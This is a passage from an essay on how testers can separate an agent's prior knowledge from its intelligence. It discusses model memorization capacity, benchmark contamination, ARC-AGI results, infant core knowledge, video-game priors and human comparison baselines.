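The learning algorithm is harder to classify. A reasonable rule is to treat it as part of the agent if its makers fixed it without the tested kind of task in mind, and to count any assumption that specifically suits those tasks as knowledge. In grid puzzles, a tester can detect such assumptions by rearranging the cells of every grid in the same way, so that the top left corner, say, always moves to the middle of the third row. This loses no information, so an algorithm that assumes nothing about which cells are neighbours will learn as well as before, but one designed to look for shapes will do worse. The drop in performance shows how much that algorithm relied on an assumption about grids. People would do terribly on the rearranged puzzles, which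 suggests how much prior knowledge they use on the ordinary ones.

An AI model also stores knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "passive knowledge" for what a model absorbs into its weights before deployment. This includes facts and loose habits of procedure, such as breaking a problem into parts. Both count as built-in knowledge if they were present when the test began and help with the tasks. Changes to the weights during the test count as learning from experience. The number of weights is a poor measure of knowledge by itself, since an untrained network of the same size has just as many weights but no knowledge.

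### Notes, tools and packaged skills

Some of what an agent uses lies outside its weights or its brain. For a language model, much of this is in the harness, the software that supplies instructions, memory and tools during a test. Changing the harness can change the score, so the tester has to specify before the test what counts as part of the agent. A model with its harness is a different agent from the model alone, just as a chess player who copies moves from a computer is a different contestant from the same player playing unaided.

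How to classify notes and prompts depends on who wrote them and when. Instructions that every test-taker receives are part of the task. Hints that a developer put in one system's prompt before the test are part of that system's built-in knowledge. Notes that the agent writes while working on the tasks record its experience. If a developer adds a hint partway through the test, the tester should record it as outside help, because the agent neither had it at the start nor found it itself.

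Tools that every test-taker has, such as a shared calculator, belong to the environment. A tool that only one agent has belongs to that agent, and so does the knowledge in it. An agent with a private calculator, for example, has the calculator's arithmetic procedures built in. A search engine is a more extreme case because nobody can list everything it makes available, which may include the answers to the test. The tester can disconnect it or at least log every query. Knowing when to use a tool counts as separate knowledge. As Zhou and colleagues point out, an agent with access to a search tool must still judge when searching is better than relying on memory, and what to do when a tool fails.

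Developers now supply much of that knowledge in packages called skills. Zhou and colleagues define an agent skill as a reusable package with three parts: a main document of instructions, supporting resources such as templates or scripts, and conditions for when to apply it. A skill for repairing software, for example, has the agent read the error logs, locate the fault, propose a fix, run the tests and revise the fix if they fail. By spring 2026, the largest platform that Zhou and colleagues list offered more than 700,000 skills.

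Skill packages can hold facts as well as know-how. Wu (2026), in *Knowledge-as-Skill*, distinguishes knowledge, which describes facts, from skills, which describe how to do something, but still stores facts in the skill format. Wu tested this on 6,221 customer-support articles. A short description of the package stays in the model's standing instructions. If the model judges the package relevant, it opens a guide called SKILL.md, then an index, and only then the articles it needs. On the pragmatic view, a tester counts facts and skills the same way, so they don't have to open every file to see which it holds.

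An agent may have thousands of skills installed and open only two during a test. The tester should count every installed skill as available and list separately the ones the agent opened. Choosing which two to open also takes ability, though the skills' descriptions help. If the agent writes a skill during the test from its own successful attempts, it has learned that skill, but in the next test the skill counts as prior knowledge. Some systems write a skill from the request alone before they start work. This only moves knowledge from the weights into a file, so the tester should count it once.

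How much a skill helps also depends on the model that reads it. Ryle would have recognised these files as written maxims, and a model that can't see when or how to apply them gains as little as his chess player did. A much stronger model may gain nothing because it already knew the procedure. The tester has to run a particular agent with and without the skill to find out how much it helps that agent.

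### Is the ability to learn knowledge too?

A serious objection to the pragmatic view is that, under these rules, it counts the ability to learn as knowledge. Whatever enables an agent to learn is stored in it and helps it reach its goals, so it is knowledge by the deletion test. Fulbright also lists "learn" among twelve basic skills of an expert, next to "recall" and "apply", and the pragmatic view counts skills as knowledge. A better learner would then have more knowledge, and a definition that favours agents with little knowledge would penalise it for learning well. If the tester discounted everything that helps the agent, nothing would be left to call intelligence, and the remaining agent could only act at random.

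The objection is right about the literal wording. An agent with almost no useful information stored in it can't achieve diverse goals, so "little knowledge" has to mean little of a narrower kind of knowledge. The rule for learning algorithms above already narrows it in one way, by counting only information specifically relevant to the tested tasks. Under that rule, a general procedure for learning from mistakes doesn't count, because it would help just as much with other tasks.

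This works well for narrow tests, but as the range of tasks grows, less of what an agent knows is specific to them. Reading and arithmetic help with nearly every task, so in a very broad test they would be left out of the count along with the learning procedure, even though they are acquired knowledge. A model trained on most of the internet might then appear to have started with almost no knowledge.

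Another restriction is to limit how much an agent can compute during a test, which helps separate what it has stored from what it works out. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, has a network that proposes moves without looking ahead and a search procedure that explores how the game might continue. Comparing its play with and without the search shows how much the search contributes. A tester can similarly compare a language model's immediate answers with those it gives after reasoning at length. Suppose it solves 40 puzzles out of 100 immediately and 75 after reasoning. The 35 extra puzzles are better evidence of intelligence than the first 40. A giant table of answers would correctly get no credit on this measure, because extra time would not improve its score.

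The comparison has several weaknesses. A model that solves 90 puzzles immediately can gain only ten more. The tester can partly correct for this by using the share of the remaining puzzles that each model then solves. By that measure, 35 out of 60 is 58 per cent and five out of ten is 50 per cent. Blind search can also produce a large gain, so the tester has to report how much computation each agent used. A more serious problem is that thinking draws on stored knowledge. Someone who knows the multiplication table gets further in an hour of calculation than someone who doesn't, and the procedure for thinking is itself stored. The method can help show how one agent reaches its results, but it can't isolate an ability that doesn't depend on knowledge.

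Stanley and Williamson's 2017 account of skill could exclude the ability to learn from what counts as knowledge, but it would also exclude AlphaZero's trained network, which was the reason for adopting the pragmatic view. They define a skill as a disposition to form knowledge when it is needed, rather than as knowledge itself. Expert cricket batsmen, for example, face balls at up to 160 kilometres an hour, and pick up where the ball is going partly from the movement of the bowler's arm before he lets go. Their skill produces a different piece of knowledge for each ball. The ability to learn could be a disposition of this kind, but so is skill at chess, which is a disposition to know which move is good in the position on the board.

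None of these replies gives a way to separate knowledge from intelligence that works for every agent, and the two are hardest to separate in large language models. Much of a model's ability to learn a new rule from a few examples came from the same training as its facts and is stored in the same weights, so nobody can erase the facts and test the ability that remains. Testers can instead choose tasks on which the facts are of little use, such as a game with newly invented rules. They still have to decide in advance which general abilities, such as reading the instructions, they won't count as knowledge.

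## Estimating what a machine knew before the test

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that researchers consider an animal's evolutionary history, earlier training and familiarity with the apparatus before crediting it with an ability. People who test machines need the same information but usually have less of it. Anyone can open a chess program's file of stored openings, but a language model stores its knowledge across billions of numbers, and the companies with the strongest models rarely publish those numbers or the training text. Testers can instead estimate how much a machine could store, measure how much data it trained on, or look for signs that it has encountered the test before. They can also choose tasks on which earlier knowledge should hardly matter.

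### How much a machine can store

A tester can compress an ordinary program's code and use the compressed length as an upper limit on the program's description length. For a neural network, the number of weights, or parameters, measures only how much space the network has for knowledge. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, whether or not anyone has trained it.

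Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much of that space can hold information about the training data. They trained small language models on strings of 64 tokens. A token is normally a word or part of a word, but here each one was a random choice from 2,048 possibilities. The strings therefore had no pattern to learn, and each contained 704 bits of information, 11 per token. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer extra bits someone with the model needs to record it. If recording a string takes 4 extra bits instead of 704, the model must have stored the other 700.

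The researchers added more strings until the total amount stored stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings. On average, the models stored 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits, and 3.8 when it took up 32. Doubling the size of each parameter therefore increased storage by only 9 per cent. These figures are lower limits, since better-trained models might store more.

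At about 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a real model of this size that trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much, so it can't have stored more than a small fraction of the text word for word. The capacity estimate is a long extrapolation, because the models in the random-string experiment had at most 20 million parameters.

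Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested facts such as the capital of a country and found that models store 2 bits per parameter. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the random-data method to another family of small models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a tester could therefore defend any figure from 80 to 380 billion bits.

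A more serious problem is that these experiments measure how much detail a model can memorise, and much of what a model knows is not memorised detail. On ordinary text, the models in the 2025 experiments memorised until they reached capacity and then began to learn patterns that many texts share. Morris and colleagues deliberately count those patterns separately, because a model that correctly gives 2^100 may have calculated it rather than recalled it. But a general method for calculating is also knowledge in the pragmatic sense, and it helps more on most tests than any memorised passage.

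When a company doesn't disclose a model's size, testers can estimate it by quizzing the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a scientist whom hardly anyone cites. Nobody can work out such facts by reasoning, so a model that gets more of them right must have stored more. Li compared the scores of 93 models with their known parameter counts and used the relationship to estimate the size of closed models. The estimates are rough, and the true size could plausibly be a third of the estimate or three times as much. A model that refuses to answer questions about people will also look smaller than it is.

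### An encyclopedia and a ten-line hint

Even an exact count of stored bits would mislead a tester, because most of what a machine knows is irrelevant to any particular test. Suppose the tester invents a puzzle in which coloured blocks merge and split by new rules, and the shortest program that solves it is 500 bits long. One machine starts with a 10-billion-bit encyclopedia that covers history, chemistry and every known game except this one. A solving program that can consult the encyclopedia still needs 500 bits of its own. Another machine starts with a 4,800-bit hint (600 characters of ordinary text) that explains how the blocks behave but leaves out one exception. A program that can consult the hint needs only 50 bits of its own, to cover the exception.

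The hint supplies 90 per cent of the solution and the encyclopedia none of it. (A real encyclopedia might supply a few bits, for example by defining "merge".) If the tester counted total knowledge against each machine, the penalty for the machine with the encyclopedia would be about two million times as large, although it has to work out the whole puzzle during the test and the other machine only a tenth of it. Its makers could also improve its score by deleting the chemistry, which would not make it any better at puzzles. Only relevant knowledge should count against an agent, and Chollet's formula counts only that, measured as a share of the solution. This share has to be estimated afresh for each test, since on a history quiz the encyclopedia would help a great deal and the hint not at all.

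In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues describe something close to the ten-line hint. They trained a 7.6-billion-parameter language model further on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, but let the training change only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model's score rose from 76 to 91 per cent. The size of that gain is uncertain, because the figure for the original model in one of the paper's tables is 88 per cent, taken from another group. But in the same table, a 13-number update from training on harder problems raises the score on a set of competition problems from 30 to 54.5 per cent.

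The 208-bit update is too small to hold a mathematics course, so it must have worked mainly by steering the model towards methods it already had. The researchers note that the model may have met similar problems in its earlier training. The same 208 bits would be useless in an untrained network. A tester therefore can't assign a value to each piece of knowledge separately and add up the values, because how useful a piece is depends on what else the agent knows.

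Even a small program can start with knowledge that helps it on a test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a program that solves 20 per cent of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with only 76,000 parameters. Its parameters are random when it starts each puzzle, and it trains on that puzzle alone, so all its built-in knowledge is in its code. Its designers gave the network symmetries that suit grid puzzles, and a tester who looked only at the program's size would miss how much they help.

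### Counting the training data

Makers of language models sometimes publish the number of tokens a model trained on, but this number is a poor guide to relevant knowledge. Trillions of tokens of news and shopping pages may contain little about a given test, and the thousandth copy of a page adds almost nothing to the first.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measures earlier training in a better unit, the amount of task data it replaces. Suppose a trained model reaches a certain level after 1,000 examples of a task, and an untrained network of the same size needs 50,000. The earlier training was then worth 49,000 examples of that task, however many tokens it took. This is close to what a tester wants to know. But measuring it requires training a second network from scratch, which is extremely expensive at the size of today's leading models. It also requires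 thousands of examples, which a new kind of puzzle doesn't have.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show how much total training computation can mislead in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. With equal training computation, the newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and by 19 points on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same extra practice on each kind of task. Afterwards, the lead was about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

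The newer models appear mostly to have had more practice at answering these kinds of questions. The extra practice for GSM8K was 200 million tokens. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, that would be one token in 75,000, too few to detect from any published total.

The extra practice can also be used on its own, because it makes relevant knowledge more equal without anyone having to measure it. It works less well for reasoning tasks. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), the same model can get substantially different scores depending on its practice set, so the choice of set affects the ranking.

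### Looking for the test in the training data

Contamination occurs when a system's training data include test tasks or close variants of them. If the training data are public, a tester can search them for such tasks. The usual filters detect shared wording, such as a run of 13 identical words, so they miss rephrased tasks.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its makers publish in full, for rephrased test tasks. They used one program to find passages similar in meaning to a test task and another model to judge whether solving the passage would be enough to solve the task. They found at least one such duplicate for 76 per cent of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises.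 No standard filter they tried would have removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. They also found at least 49.5 per cent of a logic test, ZebraLogic, word for word in data that Olmo's makers had already filtered. The makers have since corrected this.

The figure for MBPP is less serious than it seems. One of the exercises is to write a program that flattens a nested list, which any programmer may have done at some point. It is unclear whether to call that contamination or ordinary learning, but it counts as relevant knowledge in a knowledge-relative measure either way.

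Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how much duplicates help. They trained models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were rephrased questions from half of a reasoning test. That is about the rate of duplicates they found in real data. Scores on the other half, which the models had not seen in any form, rose by 10 to 11 points. In related experiments, scores on similar tests from other sources mostly didn't rise, though those tests were imperfect comparisons. The models had learned something about this kind of question, which a search for copies of individual questions would not detect.

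However, finding test material in the training data doesn't prove that it helped. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) compared models trained on the test questions, without the answers, to models trained on other text of the same kind. The first group had no advantage across 25 tasks. The models were older and much smaller than current ones, so the result may not hold today.

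Developers now run broader searches themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-copies and similar meaning. Such a check can rule out overlap between the test and the tasks a developer adds, but not between the test and the text the model was trained on earlier.

The 2025 memorization experiments suggest that when a modern model's training data are secret, a tester can't tell whether they included a particular text by measuring how well the model predicts it. Any single text stands out less when a model has more training data per parameter. Morris and colleagues calculate that the method does no better than guessing at 100 tokens per parameter, and the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens had nearly 1,900.

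A tester can still alter the tasks. A model that has memorised an answer will often fail when the numbers change, while one that understands the method should still solve the problem. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), a small model trained on GSM8K problems solved about 68 per cent of the standard test questions, but averaged about 40 per cent on five altered sets. Familiarity doesn't explain the whole gap, because some altered sets use larger numbers or add irrelevant details, which make the problems harder for anybody. A tester should therefore give both versions to people as well, and attribute only the model's extra drop to familiarity. The method also can't detect knowledge general enough to apply to the altered tasks too.

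A third check compares a model's scores on tasks written before and after its training ended. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 contest problems from before that date and 55 of 100 from after it. The older problems may have been in its training data, or the contest may have become harder. Testing a second model whose training ended a year later can help distinguish these explanations. If its drop in scores also comes a year later, harder problems are an unlikely explanation. But new problems often resemble old ones, so even a model that does equally well on both may owe much of its score to training on similar problems.

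### Tasks that nobody could prepare for

Because a machine's relevant knowledge is hard to estimate, a tester can try to design a test for which everyone has almost none. ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, were attempts to do this. Each puzzle follows its own rule, which the test-taker must infer from a few pairs of grids. Solving it should require only basic knowledge that young children share, such as what an object is and how to count. The official scores come from puzzles that the designers keep secret.

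This worked for several years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the secret ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached more than 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, thinks knowledge of the tests explains part of the rise.

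Its most concrete evidence is a line from Gemini's reasoning. The Foundation sends each puzzle to a model as grids of digits, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. While working on one puzzle, Gemini wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In the test's colour code, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. Nothing in the digits implies those colours, so the model had almost certainly learned the code in training and recognised the format.

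That is good evidence of exposure, but not necessarily to the secret puzzles. The Foundation publishes hundreds of ARC puzzles for practice, and a model could have learned the colour code from public material. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help much with finding a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't say how much the exposure raised scores, or whether it was deliberate.

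*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could prepare a model for secret puzzles without seeing them. The model invents puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and the cycle repeats. After millions of puzzles, the model will have practised something close to nearly any puzzle the designers might have kept back. Keeping puzzles secret therefore gives little protection if they are of the same kind as the public ones.

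Teams that publish their methods have used lookalikes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) describes how a language model can write programs that generate new puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples. The Foundation says only that it believes something similar happened with the large commercial models, whether by accident or on purpose. Lookalikes alone don't seem to be enough, since the 2025 winners scored just 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, with a much smaller model and a tight limit on computing costs.

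The Foundation's remedy in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, was to deliberately make the secret games different from the public ones. It also checked new games against old ones for hidden similarity, and treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. These measures remove much of the benefit of practising on the public games, though a developer could still train on a very wide range of invented ones.

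### Is AI reasoning bound to what a model knows?

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued from the ARC results that AI reasoning is "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", while human reasoning isn't. They think current AI can reliably automate a kind of task if its training data cover the field well enough and the answers can be checked. If they are right, a high score in a well-covered field is weak evidence of how a system will do elsewhere.

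In 2025, AI systems made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at a leading programming contest. These fields are all well covered, with plenty of examples and answers that can be checked, but success in them can't show that the coverage was necessary. Showing that would require failures in poorly covered fields, with no other likely cause for those failures. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, came close to providing this evidence. People could solve every game without preparation, while the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent. But the games also required exploration, memory and working out the goal, and the scoring penalised wasted moves heavily, so poor coverage was only one possible reason for the low scores.

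Vahdati and colleagues agree with the Foundation, and see the 2025 winners' need for so many artificial examples as confirmation. But they also say they can't tell whether the large models' gains come from better reasoning or from contamination. This uncertainty weakens their claim and the case against it equally.

Li's results count against a simple version of the claim. In 100 models with known release dates, newer models did not know detectably more rare facts than older ones of the same size. Other researchers have found that reasoning ability for a given size has risen quickly, so reasoning can improve without a larger store of facts. The Foundation could reply that coverage includes methods and worked solutions, which Li deliberately left out of the questions. CompressARC is a different kind of exception because it solves some puzzles without any earlier training, although its designers'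 choices contribute to its success.

The open mathematical problems that models solved later in 2026 fit the Foundation's two conditions, because mathematics is well covered and proofs can be checked. For these problems, however, "coverage" can only mean familiarity with a field's methods, which human mathematicians also need. The difference between models and people is then how far each can go beyond what they know, and the Foundation grants that current models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from their training.

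The claim could also become circular. If a model succeeds at something unexpected, a defender can always say that its training must have covered the field. Testers can rule this out only by measuring coverage before the test. Torres Montoya (2020), in *Computational principles of intelligence*, makes a similar demand of any intelligence test, and suggests that a tester can meet it by supplying the training data. One could train several models that are identical except for how much material about a field their training data contains, then give them all problems increasingly unlike that material. If the claim is right, the models trained on little of it should fail soon after the problems become unfamiliar, however well they reason elsewhere. Training such models at the size of today's best would be very expensive, and smaller models might fail only because of their size.

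## Estimating what people bring to the test

Testers usually compare a machine's score with a human score, so if they estimate what the machine knew beforehand, they must also estimate what the people knew. An adult facing an unfamiliar puzzle already knows a lot that helps. Some of this knowledge comes from school, some from ordinary life, and some is probably innate. Nobody can read it directly from a brain, but psychologists can study what infants expect before anyone has taught them and how adults cope when familiar cues are removed.

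### What infants already expect

Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, argues that children learn fast because they start with at least six systems of core knowledge, which cover places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. These systems work automatically and unconsciously from early infancy and throughout life. Their representations are abstract, so an infant expects any object, whether a car or a grape, to be solid and to move along a continuous path, and expects any agent, whether a person or a hen, to act efficiently towards goals.

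Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long babies look, because they look longer at things that have changed or that they didn't expect. In one experiment, 4-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. If the two visible ends moved back and forth together, the babies took them for one connected rod. If the rod stayed still, they had no expectation either way. Newborns who hear a series of syllables look longer at a picture with the same number of objects than at one with a very different number, such as 12 instead of 4. They can't tell 4 from 8, but six-month-olds can. Disoriented toddlers in a rectangular room use the room's shape to search for a hidden toy and ignore a brightly coloured wall, as rats do.

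Newly hatched chicks pass some of the same tests with objects, which suggests that the knowledge doesn't have to come from experience. But this knowledge is much narrower than common sense. When a toy duck and a shoe appeared in turn from behind a screen, 10-month-olds were no more surprised to find one object behind the screen than two.

These limits matter to anyone who designs a test around core knowledge, as Chollet did with ARC-AGI. Infants have a rough sense of large numbers, and the object system can track only about three things exactly. A puzzle that depends on counting seven squares therefore requires something children learn later. The list of core systems has also changed. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) listed four and a possible fifth.

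### Hiding what players know

Adults bring far more than core knowledge to a test. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this extra knowledge helps players in a small platform game. The player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players knew only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. The researchers also made versions that hid or changed familiar cues but kept the underlying structure and shortest route, and 120 new people played each version.

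| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
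| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. The pictures mattered more, partly because players worked out the goal from them. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When the key and the door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

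Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important cue is that some things stand out as objects worth exploring, followed by the rule that things that look alike behave alike. The completion times support this ranking less firmly than they seem to, because the two versions of the game that tested these cues also hid others. Decoys added 3.4 minutes to a game that already took 4.3, an increase of about 80 per cent. Drawing the objects as plain blocks added only 2.5 minutes to the original game, but more than doubled the time. The ranking therefore depends on whether one compares added minutes or percentage increases. The combined effect of the cues is much clearer, since people took 11 times as long when every visual cue was hidden, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

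In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. A learning program with no prior knowledge of princesses or ladders needed about 4 million either way. People were therefore about 1,300 times as efficient as the program with the pictures and about 600 times without them, so changing the artwork alone removed about half of their advantage. Part of the remaining advantage also came from knowledge rather than intelligence, since the players still knew how things fall and that games have goals. The program had some built-in knowledge too. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network is built on the assumption that they do.

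Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Evolution as a training run

If infants start with core knowledge, evolution must have supplied much of it, and people disagree about how to count that. One view treats evolution as a vast training run. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) describes learning within each lifetime as nested inside natural selection across generations. Selection has acted on quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. If each life counted as a single example, one quadrillion lives would be nearly 70 times the 15 trillion tokens in a modern model's training data.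 Each life contains far more experience than a token, but selection uses little of it, mainly the number of offspring.

The usual reply is that hardly any of this could reach a newborn, because it has to pass through the genome. Zador compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 in total. Naming the target of one connection takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter described the brain.

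At the rate Morris and colleagues measured, a language model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, nearly five times the genome's total.

This arithmetic limits only the amount of inherited information, and even a small amount can be useful, as with the 208-bit update that improved a language model's mathematics. Inherited information can also produce quite specific behaviour. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own species. A genome can pass on such behaviour without a wiring diagram by encoding rules for growing a brain, just as one short rule can connect every cell in a grid to its neighbours. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* models this by passing a neural network's wiring through a much smaller "genome", and suggests that this compression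 favours simple circuits that can be reused and can adapt to change. Such rules may be especially valuable in a test of unfamiliar tasks.

The number of lives describes how much data went into people's starting knowledge, and the genome's size limits how much of that knowledge each person inherits. A tester can compare evolution's data with a machine's training data, or the genome's size with the machine's storage capacity, but comparing evolution's data with the machine's capacity would make no sense.

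### A childhood of words

What an adult has learned since birth also counts as built-in knowledge when the test begins, and the genome puts no limit on it. Language is the easiest part to estimate. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts a child's input at 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives 350 million by college age. At 1.3 tokens per word, a model that trains on 15 trillion tokens processes about 11.5 trillion words, which is about 115,000 times as many as the 13-year-old has encountered and 33,000 times as many as the college student.

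Word counts leave out most of a child's experience, because children also see and touch things and talk with people. We therefore can't tell from the ratio how much of the gap comes from innate knowledge, other senses or a better way of learning.

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, instead limits what language models bring to the test by training them on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries roughly matched a model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. These entries did worse than people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks and scored little better than guessing on world knowledge. In the 100-million-word category, the best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the previous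 year's winning method, retrained for comparison, reached 63.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added Dutch and Chinese for the fourth round. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the highest English BLiMP score in the new multilingual category was 80.75 per cent as of early May 2026. *Reading Without a Reader* reports almost the same score, 80.5 per cent, for a model trained on about 300 billion tokens. A model can evidently reach this level of grammar with far less text. Meaning seems harder to learn. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but less on meaning and world knowledge.

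Even the grammar comparison somewhat favours the models. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that an entry may go through its 100 million words ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers have argued that people keep learning from what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating this as equivalent to repeated training. Much of the training text is also unlike what children hear, and only about 10 per cent of the 2024 winner's data was speech addressed to children. Despite these advantages, the models they reviewed generally did worse than people on syntax.

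Frank's results suggest that part of the human advantage develops during childhood. Using parents' reports on 1,841 children, Frank modelled the odds that a child says a given word as proportional to t^κ, where t is the child's age and κ measures acceleration. If κ were 1, doubling the child's age would double the odds. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had κ values of about 1.

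The acceleration could come from a maturing brain or from children using the language they know to learn more. Frank's data can't separate these causes, but a tester who wants to count learned knowledge but not innate ability would have to.

### Tests that were meant to leave knowledge out

Psychologists have tried to avoid the problem by choosing questions that should depend little on schooling and culture. Raven's Progressive Matrices, from the 1930s, consists of 60 patterns, each with a missing piece. Cattell, who distinguished fluid from crystallized ability, published a Culture Fair test in 1949. If tests like these measured only inborn ability, average scores should barely change from one generation to the next, because a population's genes change slowly.

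Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries throughout the 20th century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. British children's average on Raven's matrices rose by 14 IQ points between 1942 and 2008. An average child from 1942 would score 86 by the standards of 2008, below about 82 per cent of the later children. Flynn thought it absurd to conclude that earlier generations were so much less intelligent. He attributed the rise to schooling and modern work, which had taught people to classify things abstractly and look for rules, as the matrices require.

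Better nutrition and health may explain some of the rise, so the 14 points don't measure knowledge alone. But the rise does show that upbringing can move scores on a test without words by nearly one standard deviation (15 IQ points), the usual unit of spread between people.

Practice changes scores much faster. People who take a cognitive test a second time gain about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, or roughly 4 IQ points, and more if the questions are the same or somebody has coached them. A machine that scores between the two averages would therefore beat the human average only on the first attempt. Testers should record how much experience their human volunteers have with similar tests. They could also give everyone the same practice session first, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with language models.

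### Charging, exempting or matching

A tester who counts evolution as part of what people bring to a test can get opposite rankings depending on the unit. Suppose a person and an 8-billion-parameter model do equally well. If the tester counts training examples, the person ranks lower, because evolution's quadrillion lives outnumber the model's 15 trillion tokens. If the tester counts inherited or stored bits, the person ranks higher, at least until the tester adds what the person has learned since birth. Evolution also contributed to the model, since evolved people designed it and wrote most of its training text. Counting that shared history for both does little to separate them.

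If knowledge from evolution is exempt, the measure counts only what each side learned after birth or after its makers switched it on. This suits comparisons between people, who all inherit much the same core knowledge. In comparisons with machines, it strongly favours people, who would then rank first by a factor of 33,000, measured in words. It is also hard to call fair, because an infant's inborn knowledge that objects are solid would be exempt, while the same knowledge would count against a model that learned it from text.

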